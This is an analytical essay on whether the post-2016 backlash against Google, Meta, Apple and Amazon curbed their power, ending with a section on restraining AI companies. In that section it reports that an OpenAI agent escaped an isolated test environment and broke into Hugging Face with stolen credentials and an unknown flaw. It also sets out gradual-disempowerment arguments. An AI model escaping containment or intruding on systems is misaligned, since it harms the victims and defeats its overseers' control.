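Google's yearly share of worldwide search has stayed between 89.8% and 92.6% since 2010, according to *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*, and averaged 90.4% from January to September 2026. The share fell below 90% in the last three months of 2024 and again in February 2026, but recovered each time, as Search Engine Journal reports. In October 2026 it was 91%, according to Searchlab (2026). The European fines, the choice screens and the American ruling against Google all came in this period, and none had an obvious effect on these figures.

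Control of phone operating systems has changed just as little. By the end of 2016 Apple's and Google's systems already ran more than 99% of new smartphones, and they run about 99% of phones in use today. Amazon's share of American online retail is harder to track because older estimates are not comparable with newer ones. The research company eMarketer cut its estimate from 47% to 38% in 2019, after Amazon disclosed more about its sales. The share was still about 38% in 2024.

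Digital advertising is the main exception. By one widely used estimate, Google and Facebook's combined share of the American market fell from about 55% in 2017 to 48% in 2022. But much of the difference went to Amazon, whose advertising revenue reached $56 billion in 2024. This gave advertisers another large platform to deal with, but newspapers and other websites gained little.

The table below compares the finances of the two largest advertising companies, using results published by Alphabet (2017), Facebook (2017) and Meta (2026), and Verdict's summary of Alphabet's 2025 results. Market values are estimated by multiplying the share price by the number of shares. Facebook's early 2017 share price comes from Fortune (2017).

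| | 2016 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's revenue | $90.3 billion | $402.8 billion | 4.5 times |
| Alphabet's profit | $19.5 billion | $132.2 billion | 6.8 times |
| Meta's revenue | $27.6 billion | $201.0 billion | 7.3 times |
| Meta's profit | $10.2 billion | $60.5 billion | 5.9 times |
| Alphabet's market value | $580 billion (January 2017) | $3.5 trillion (November 2026) | 6 times |
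| Meta's market value | $390 billion (February 2017) | Nearly $2 trillion (September 2026) | 5 times |

American consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so inflation explains little of this growth. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, slightly more than tripled between early 2017 and November 2026. Both companies therefore grew much faster than the index, even though it includes them.

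A company can earn more without gaining power over anyone, for example by selling a new product. Google's cloud computing business earned $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is more than all of Alphabet earned in the last quarter of 2016, but Google competes with Amazon and Microsoft for those customers.

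Profit margins and prices are better evidence of power, because stronger competition usually forces a company to accept less for each sale. Alphabet's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 26% in 2016 to 32% in 2025. Meta's fell from 45% to 41%, but only because the company lost $19.2 billion on virtual reality and related products. Its apps alone had a margin of 52%. Meta also raised its average price per advertisement by 9% in 2025 and still sold 12% more of them. Some of the price increase may reflect better targeting, which makes each advertisement worth more to the buyer. Even so, customers of both companies do not appear to have found better alternatives.

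App stores have changed more. In 2016 iPhone owners could generally install apps only from Apple's store, and developers could not tell customers about lower prices elsewhere. Neither restriction still applies in the EU, where Apple's standard commission has fallen from 30% to 26%. American developers can also send customers to their own websites. Most small developers got a larger reduction earlier. In November 2020, three months after Epic sued and before any court had ruled, Apple announced that it would halve its commission to 15% for developers earning up to $1 million a year. These developers made up about 98% of those who paid commission but brought in about 5% of the store's revenue, so Apple gave up very little revenue.

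### Data and attention

People can refuse some kinds of tracking much more easily than in 2016, and many do when Apple's prompt or the Digital Markets Act makes a company ask permission. But after several delays, Google dropped its 2020 plan to stop supporting third-party cookies in its Chrome browser, so Chrome still allows them by default. These cookies let advertising companies follow people from one website to another. British competition officials had worried that removing them would hurt Google's rivals more than Google, which can learn about people from its own services.

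Platforms have also found ways to sell more of people's attention. Facebook had 1.23 billion daily users in December 2016, and 3.58 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in December 2025. The later figure includes Instagram and WhatsApp, so the difference does not measure Facebook's own growth. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta showed 18% more advertisements than a year earlier but had only 7% more daily users, so the average user saw about 10% more advertisements.

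The two-hour limit for teenagers in Meta's settlement is the first large default restriction in the United States on how long someone can use its apps, and adults have no equivalent limit.

### Control over what people see

Until 2016 Instagram showed posts in the order people made them. It then began ranking them, and people now spend most of their time on Meta's apps looking at material other than friends' posts. Meta's ranking choices therefore matter more than they did before the backlash. Europeans can choose a feed that does not use a profile of them, but this is useful only if the choice lasts, and in October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching people back to the personalised feed.

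Outsiders can inspect some things that were secret in 2016. Facebook opened a public library of political advertisements in 2018, after the discovery of Russian advertisements on the platform, and the Digital Services Act added audits, risk reports and a database of removals. But researchers lost two of their best tools. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists had used to find out which posts were spreading on Facebook. European researchers now have a legal right to data that American researchers may be unable to get.

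Transparency rules can also lead a platform to withdraw a service. In October 2025 Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU because they considered its new disclosure rules unworkable. This ended the kind of targeting that made Cambridge Analytica notorious, but it deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters.

### Governments as customers

The best evidence that governments have become less deferential to large technology platforms is that several passed strict laws over the companies' objections. Ireland's treatment of Apple shows how deferential a government could once be. In August 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland went to court alongside Apple to avoid receiving the money, because it feared losing foreign investment. They lost in September 2024.

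Governments have come to depend more on the companies' services. Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018, but in December 2022 the Pentagon chose it, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. This dependence especially worries foreign governments. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software.

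A government that depends on a platform can still regulate it, as the EU did when it designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. But a dependent government has more to lose if the company withdraws a service, and changing suppliers can take years. The power companies gain from this dependence has probably grown since 2016, while their ability to prevent new laws has weakened in Europe and Australia and remained strong in the US Congress.

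### How large the penalties are

Headlines usually give penalties in billions, which makes them look larger than they are relative to the size of these companies. The table compares each penalty with the company's worldwide revenue in 2025. *Big Tech faces Big Resistance* (Mills, 2026) reports Amazon's settlement over Prime subscriptions.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Equivalent in revenue |
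|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, New Mexico privacy judgment (under appeal) | $25 billion | 12.4% | 45 days |
| Meta, settlement with 47 states | Up to $17 billion | 8.5% | 31 days |
| Amazon, Prime subscriptions | $2.5 billion | 0.35% | 30 hours |
| Google, Digital Markets Act | €890 million ($1.02 billion) | 0.25% | 22 hours |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act | €200 million ($228 million) | 0.11% | 10 hours |

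Spread evenly over the ten-year payment period, the $17 billion settlement would cost Meta $1.7 billion a year, about three days of its 2025 revenue. The total is less than Meta lost on virtual reality and related products in 2025 alone. Relative to Meta's size, it is about as large as the FTC's 2019 privacy penalty, which was 9% of the company's revenue for the previous year. Penalties against Meta have therefore grown in dollars mainly because Meta has grown.

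Comparing a penalty with a company's worldwide revenue can make the penalty look more lenient than it is. The company has to pay from its profits, and $17 billion is 28% of Meta's profit for 2025. Worldwide revenue also includes money from countries and products unrelated to the case.

### When a fine deters

In theory, a fine deters a practice if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it gains from the practice. The company will consider that regulators might not catch it, that it might win on appeal, and that it can invest the money until it has to pay.

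Suppose a practice earns a company €1 billion, and the company thinks it has a 50% chance of being fined. Any fine would arrive after six years and seven months, the median lag for the main responses to platforms. Invested at 8% a year, the €1 billion would by then have grown to about €1.66 billion. Because the company expects to pay only half the time, the fine would have to be about €3.3 billion to make the practice unprofitable. A fine equal to the original €1 billion would leave the company well ahead on average.

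Companies do weigh likely penalties against revenue. According to a 2025 Reuters report, an internal Meta document estimated that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. The document said this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over those ads. Meta said the documents gave a selective view of its work against scams. If the estimate was right, a fine of the expected size would have been a cost of doing business.

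Daily penalties avoid part of this problem because they continue for as long as the practice does. Xinhua reports that the Commission can fine Google up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply with the July 2026 decision. For Alphabet, the maximum is about $55 million a day. Penalties at that rate would exceed the original fine in less than three weeks and reach about $20 billion in a year. But the Commission has to be willing to impose them, and Google will probably argue that it has already complied.

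Courts can also threaten executives personally. Apple let American developers include links without charging them only after a judge banned the commission and referred the company's conduct to prosecutors, and it continued to appeal. The judge imposed no fine, so an order's effectiveness depends only partly on the size of the penalty.

### Separating law from competition

TikTok did more than any regulator to change what Meta offers. After TikTok became popular, Instagram introduced its own short videos, Reels, in 2020. By late 2025 Meta was earning revenue from Reels at an annual rate of more than $50 billion. Competition had made Meta copy the feature that many parents and regulators find most worrying. A new competitor can therefore reduce a company's share of people's attention without making its service any safer.

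AI assistants may have a similar effect on search. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said that people made about a fifth as many search-like requests on ChatGPT as on Google. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* that Fry did not give a figure for Google, a period or a region. Two marketing software companies put the proportion lower, at 12% and 7.5%.

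The usual figures for Google's market share compare it only with other search engines, so they leave out ChatGPT. Google handles about 90 of every 100 ordinary searches. If ChatGPT handles 12% as many as Google, it adds about 11 to the total, and Google's share falls to 90 out of 111, or 81%. Using Fry's estimate of ChatGPT's volume, Google's share would be 76%, and using the lowest estimate, it would be 84%. These figures are rough because the underlying data count visits from search engines to websites, not searches. They also leave out Google's own assistant, Gemini, which has 1 billion users. Hale reported in June 2026 that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini (*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

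People seem to be using AI alongside Google more than replacing Google with it. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Google's search revenue kept growing in 2026, but its year-over-year growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions directly, earns less per search than ordinary results. *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* (Silverio, 2026) concludes that AI has made the search market larger and reduced Google's share of it.

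Investors reacted much more strongly to these results than they had to the antitrust remedies. Alphabet's shares fell 13% the day after it announced them, reducing its market value by about $500 billion, roughly 40 times the total of the EU competition fines against Google that still stand. Some investors may have been worried about Google's spending on AI rather than about its search business, since the company had invested $51 billion in a single quarter.

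The law may still have mattered. Judge Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive contracts for Gemini, so a phone maker that takes Google's assistant can also take a competitor's. If OpenAI gains ground on phones, his order may be part of the reason, but nobody will be able to say how much it contributed. It is also easy to give the law too much credit. Google showed 14% fewer advertisements on other companies' websites in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). In a few years, readers might attribute this drop to Judge Brinkema's ruling on advertising technology, but she announced her remedies only in the last month of that quarter.

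The most reliable way to identify a law's effect is to compare what the same company does in places with and without that law. Apple cut its standard commission to 26% for developers in the EU but did not extend those terms worldwide, so EU law is a more likely explanation than competition or a change in Apple's costs. The same comparison suggests that the EU is also responsible for the less personalised advertisements on Instagram. This method cannot be used for market share in search, because AI assistants arrived almost everywhere at once.

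### Purchases and practices that companies gave up

The backlash has led competition authorities to examine the platforms' purchases much more closely since 2016, an effect that a list of rulings doesn't show. In 2022 Britain's regulator ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images it had bought two years earlier, and Meta sold it for a small fraction of the purchase price. The case was minor, but it is one of the few in which a large platform has faced a structural remedy.

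In January 2024 Amazon abandoned its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, because the European Commission was likely to block it. The Commission feared that Amazon would make rival vacuum cleaners harder to find in its online store. iRobot immediately cut about a third of its staff, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its main manufacturer, a Chinese company, took it over. Stopping the purchase kept Amazon from gaining more power, but it did not preserve a strong competitor.

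Nobody can count the purchases that companies considered but never proposed because they expected regulators to object. Companies can also change the form of a deal to make a merger review less likely. Meta spent $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies in 2025, compared with $11 million in 2024. Most of that went towards a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. Scale AI's chief executive moved to Meta, and the deal gave Meta much of what it wanted without a majority of the shares.

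Abandoning a practice may not reduce a platform's power. In March 2019 Amazon stopped forbidding American sellers to offer lower prices on other websites, a few months after a senator had asked for an investigation. The FTC now alleges that Amazon gets the same result by hiding the products of sellers who charge less elsewhere.

Pressure on a dominant company can also help rivals that are just starting out. Tim Wu argues that the government's case against Microsoft made the company more cautious about crushing Google in the early 2000s. Microsoft may instead have been slow to understand search, and the theory is almost impossible to test. If Wu is right, the main beneficiaries of today's cases could be companies that few people have heard of.

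### Whether the backlash worked

The figures on size support the view that the backlash failed. After ten years, Google still has about 90% of conventional search, two companies still control nearly every smartphone, and no American court has broken up a platform. Alphabet's profit margin has risen, and Meta can charge advertisers more each year without losing them. Most of the companies' penalties amounted to a few days' revenue, and the only serious threat to Google's main business came from a new technology. On this view, the platforms gave up practices they could do without but kept the market positions that let them invent new practices.

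The case that the backlash worked depends on what the companies may now do with their power. Mills describes the past decade as an "unwinding" of their freedom to operate, but acknowledges that they remain enormously powerful. In 2016 Apple could forbid a developer to mention a lower price, Facebook could combine data from its apps without asking users, and Instagram could send a 13-year-old notifications all night. Each of these practices is now illegal or forbidden by a settlement in Europe, the United States or both. The best measurements supporting this case are the rates at which users refuse tracking and the lower commissions in Europe. People who think the backlash worked can also argue that the companies would have grown even more without it, for example by buying more of their rivals, but no figure can confirm this.

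A company can become richer and still lose some of its platform power. That has happened in app stores and, to a smaller extent, with users' data. There is little sign of such a loss in search and advertising so far, but the American remedies are very new. A fall in the roughly 20% that Google's ad exchange keeps from each sale would be good evidence that the remedies work.

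## What the case shows about restraining AI companies

Some people fear that society will respond to AI companies as slowly as it did to platforms, and that the delay will do more damage this time. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Societies restrained the platforms late, and only in part.
2. AI companies resemble platforms in the ways that made restraint slow.
3. AI changes faster than platforms did.
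4. Society's protection against AI companies may therefore come too late.

The record since 2016 supports the claim about platforms. But the conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that a response no longer works after some point. Society as a whole faced no such deadline with the platforms. Help came too late for Foundem, which closed before the European Commission fined Google, but Apple could cut its commission as easily in 2026 as in 2016.

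### How far AI companies resemble platforms

Some of the large platform companies also develop AI or invest in it. Google and Meta develop AI systems, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. The accusations against AI companies also resemble those made against the platforms. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI by November 2026. The states say that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

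Network effects are weaker for chatbots than for social networks. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when her friends use it too, and she can easily try Google's Gemini. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations may become harder to leave, but for now an AI company has less power over its users than Facebook had.

Many of the measures that worked against platforms, such as Apple's tracking prompt and links to cheaper ways to pay, gave people a choice, but such choices do not protect those who were never customers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face could not have avoided this by choosing a different chatbot. Stronger competition could increase the danger if companies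 test their systems less so that they can release them sooner.

### How much faster AI changes

In 2022, AI image generators were promising but flawed. Some digital artists wanted to act against them immediately, while others heard that the threat was hype and waited. Within a year, the images had improved so much that many artists lost their income, according to *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023).

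Legislators had a similar experience with the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, with a few bans and strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants. ChatGPT, released 19 months later, did not fit these categories because people can use it for almost anything, so legislators had to add duties for general-purpose AI models before the Act passed in 2024. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Act let the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

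Most of the high-risk rules were also due in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some until as late as December 2027 and others until August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. December 2027 would be six years and eight months after the original proposal.

The median platform case took six years and seven months to go from a complaint to the first binding decision. At that pace, a complaint made to a regulator on the day ChatGPT came out would lead to a decision in June 2029, probably about products that hardly anyone still used. The FTC's case against Meta failed for a similar reason, because the market had changed by the time the court ruled.

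### Whether society could lose its ability to respond

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why a response to AI could come too late. It argues that governments and economies serve people reasonably well because people can steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because governments and companies depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen what happens without it.

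A government that gets most of its tax revenue from wages would lose money quickly in a general strike, and more slowly if it neglected its schools. If AI systems took over most jobs and the government taxed the systems' owners instead, strikes and bad schools would cost it much less. Citizens could still vote, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens.

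Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would correct another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying. A state can support people who have lost their jobs, but those people then rely on a state that no longer needs them. The researchers believe people can still prevent this outcome, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to do so.

The techlash gives this theory some support. Google gave up its drone contract in 2018 after protests by engineers whom it could not easily replace. A company that used AI systems to write its software would have less reason to listen to such protests. But most of the restraints on platforms came from regulators, attorneys general and juries, who did not rely on threats to withhold their labor. Kulveit and colleagues expect these institutions to weaken too once AI systems take over much of policing, lawmaking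 and legal judgment.

That is a prediction about incentives, and the comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive the loss of this dependence, which is a reason to build them early.

### Why future victims wait

People can also fail to use the power they have. Park and Tegmark modeled why workers whom AI will replace later do not help those it is replacing now. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI.

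In the model, a movement to restrict AI fights a series of battles against a movement to deploy it freely. The movement to restrict AI has *m* separate groups and its opponents have *n*. The opponents are *s* times as strong in total. Splitting a movement into more groups makes each group weaker, so the chance of winning any one battle is

p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

The loser of each battle gives up ground, and the conflict ends when one side has none left. Unless *sm* equals *n*, the movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is

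q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

A united movement has a 21% chance of winning against opponents that are three times as strong and made up of two groups. Its chance falls to 10% if it splits into two groups and to 3% if it splits into four.

Uniting costs each member something now, such as union dues or lost work, and a future victim will pay only if she expects to gain more than that. Suppose joining costs an accountant €1,000 and raises the chance of victory from 10% to 21%. If she thinks victory would be worth €20,000 to her, her expected gain from joining is about €2,200, so she would pay. But if she doubts that AI will ever replace accountants and values victory at €5,000, the expected gain is only about €550, so she would wait.

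Park and Tegmark name five attitudes that make people wait: caring little about the future, underestimating the harm, expecting to benefit from AI, thinking that defeat is certain, and thinking that victory is certain. Pessimists and optimists both wait because they believe that joining would change nothing. Companies can also encourage divisions among their opponents. Park and Tegmark's example is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter campaign that packaging companies created. It divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted companies to produce less packaging.

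Unity may be easier to achieve than the model implies, because the model lets any single member veto it. The model also leaves out people who oppose the same companies for separate reasons. Parents, school districts and attorneys general all sued Meta over harm to children without first forming a single movement, just as Polanyi's landowners supported factory laws for their own reasons.

### A public that fights back

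Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers. He argues that they describe how each change makes the next one worse but leave out reactions that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes and new laws. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also thinks the expectation of an AI breakthrough could transform politics before the breakthrough happens, and calls this a "social singularity".

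Part of this criticism is unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and taxes on AI, and explain why they expect companies to look for ways around them. Resistance can also fail, as the Luddites' did against the power loom. Jedlička accepts that the reactions he describes could take decades, that governments could suppress them, and that past recoveries do not guarantee another.

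Events in 2026 support him on one point, since the American public has not been passive. It has mainly opposed data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI systems. Mills cites a survey in which 61% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, 12 percentage points more than four months earlier. She also cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The count does not separate short delays from cancellations, and companies were still building more than 1,500 data centres, about half as many as were already operating.

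In the midterm elections on 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans (PBS News, 2026, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*). The next governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres that could cost Texas about $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

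Democrats also won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure probably overstates the effect, because people tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it, and American voters usually turn against the president's party at midterms anyway.

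The election also tested whether the industry's money could win races. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Those funded by crypto and AI companies lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that had a result, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Most of the losing money came from crypto companies, which spent more than $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI groups' largest general election expense was nearly $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in that state, who lost.

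These losses are weak evidence that AI companies cannot influence elections, because their super PACs avoided most of the close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. They were much bolder in the primaries, where two networks spent $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June but said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

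The industry was also divided. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company largely funded the biggest network, Leading the Future, while Anthropic backed a rival network that supports some regulation. Such divisions could make AI companies easier to regulate than an industry that lobbies together.

### Laws and lawsuits

Rules on what AI systems do have been harder to pass than limits on data centres. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far smaller than the fines platforms easily paid. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, but later postponed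 it. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's law as the test case for state rules.

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court. In June 2026 a House Democrat and a House Republican drafted a bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase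 State AI* (2026).

Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026) points out that the new Congress may want stricter rules, but Trump can veto them. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects states to keep their differing laws but thinks a federal standard is possible. A similar disagreement over state laws helped block a federal privacy law for years.

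State attorneys general could act without waiting for Congress. In June 2026, Florida announced the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the break-in at Hugging Face, a coalition of attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

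California sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that every major AI developer faces the same problem, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the incident.

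The table compares these intervals with similar ones for platforms.

| Interval | Platforms | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| From a product's launch to a state lawsuit over harm to users | 13 years (Instagram to the joint suit by 33 states) | About 3½ years (ChatGPT to Florida's suit) |
| From public evidence of a problem to a lawsuit | 2 years 1 month (Instagram's leaked research to the same joint suit) | 4 months (Hugging Face break-in to California's suit) |
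| From the proposal of an EU law to its adoption | 1 year 9 months (Digital Markets Act) to 4 years 3 months (GDPR) | 3 years 2 months (AI Act) |
| From an American lawsuit to the first binding order | 2 years 10 months (child safety) to 4 years 11 months (Google search) | None yet |

Governments have sued AI companies much sooner than they sued platforms, but the new cases go through the same kind of courts. If California's case takes as long as the American platform cases in the table, the first binding order will come between September 2029 and October 2031. A settlement or a temporary order could come earlier.

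### Slowing construction is not controlling AI

Opposition to data centres has produced results much faster than lawsuits have. In September 2026 Greg Abbott, then campaigning for re-election as governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. But restricting where companies can put their computers does not limit what AI systems do on them. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face while running in existing data centres.

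Voters also had other aims. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else, without making its AI systems any safer.

Slower construction could still give legislators time. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity. A serious shortage of computers would probably slow AI development, but it might also lead companies to save computing power by cutting safety research before new products. States could get more from their control over construction by giving permits only to companies that let independent experts test their AI systems.

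### What has changed since the platforms

Several differences improve society's chances of restraining AI companies:

- **Visible buildings.** Facebook could reach a new town without building anything there. AI companies need land, power and permits, which gives local voters a way to stop them.
- **Earlier alarm.** Many people worried about AI before it had become part of their daily lives, whereas the techlash began when Facebook already had more than a billion users.
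- **Experienced officials.** Bonta sued OpenAI less than three months after he announced the Meta settlement.
- **Existing law.** New Mexico has already won a case against Meta using laws on deception and public nuisance. Neither requires proof of a monopoly.

Other differences make restraint harder:

- **Speed.** An AI system can change completely between a complaint and a judgment.
- **National rivalry.** Governments fear that strict rules would let other countries overtake them, especially in military technology. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if cautious countries fall behind, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.
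- **Government reliance.** In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It may be reluctant to support rules that restrict its own suppliers.
- **Overlap with the platforms.** Google and Meta can pay for AI, and for the lawyers to defend it, with their advertising profits.

These differences matter most when a court could not repair the harm. If a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, a settlement in 2029 could still protect the next group of teenagers, as Meta's may. A judgment in 2029 would help much less if an AI system had shut down a hospital network in 2027, or if governments had already stopped depending on their citizens. Only rules that apply in advance could prevent such harms.

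California and the EU already have some rules of this kind for the most capable AI models. But they rely heavily on companies to assess and report their own risks, a weakness they share with the Digital Services Act. To work better, the rules would need regulators who can test an AI system themselves and block its release while the company appeals.
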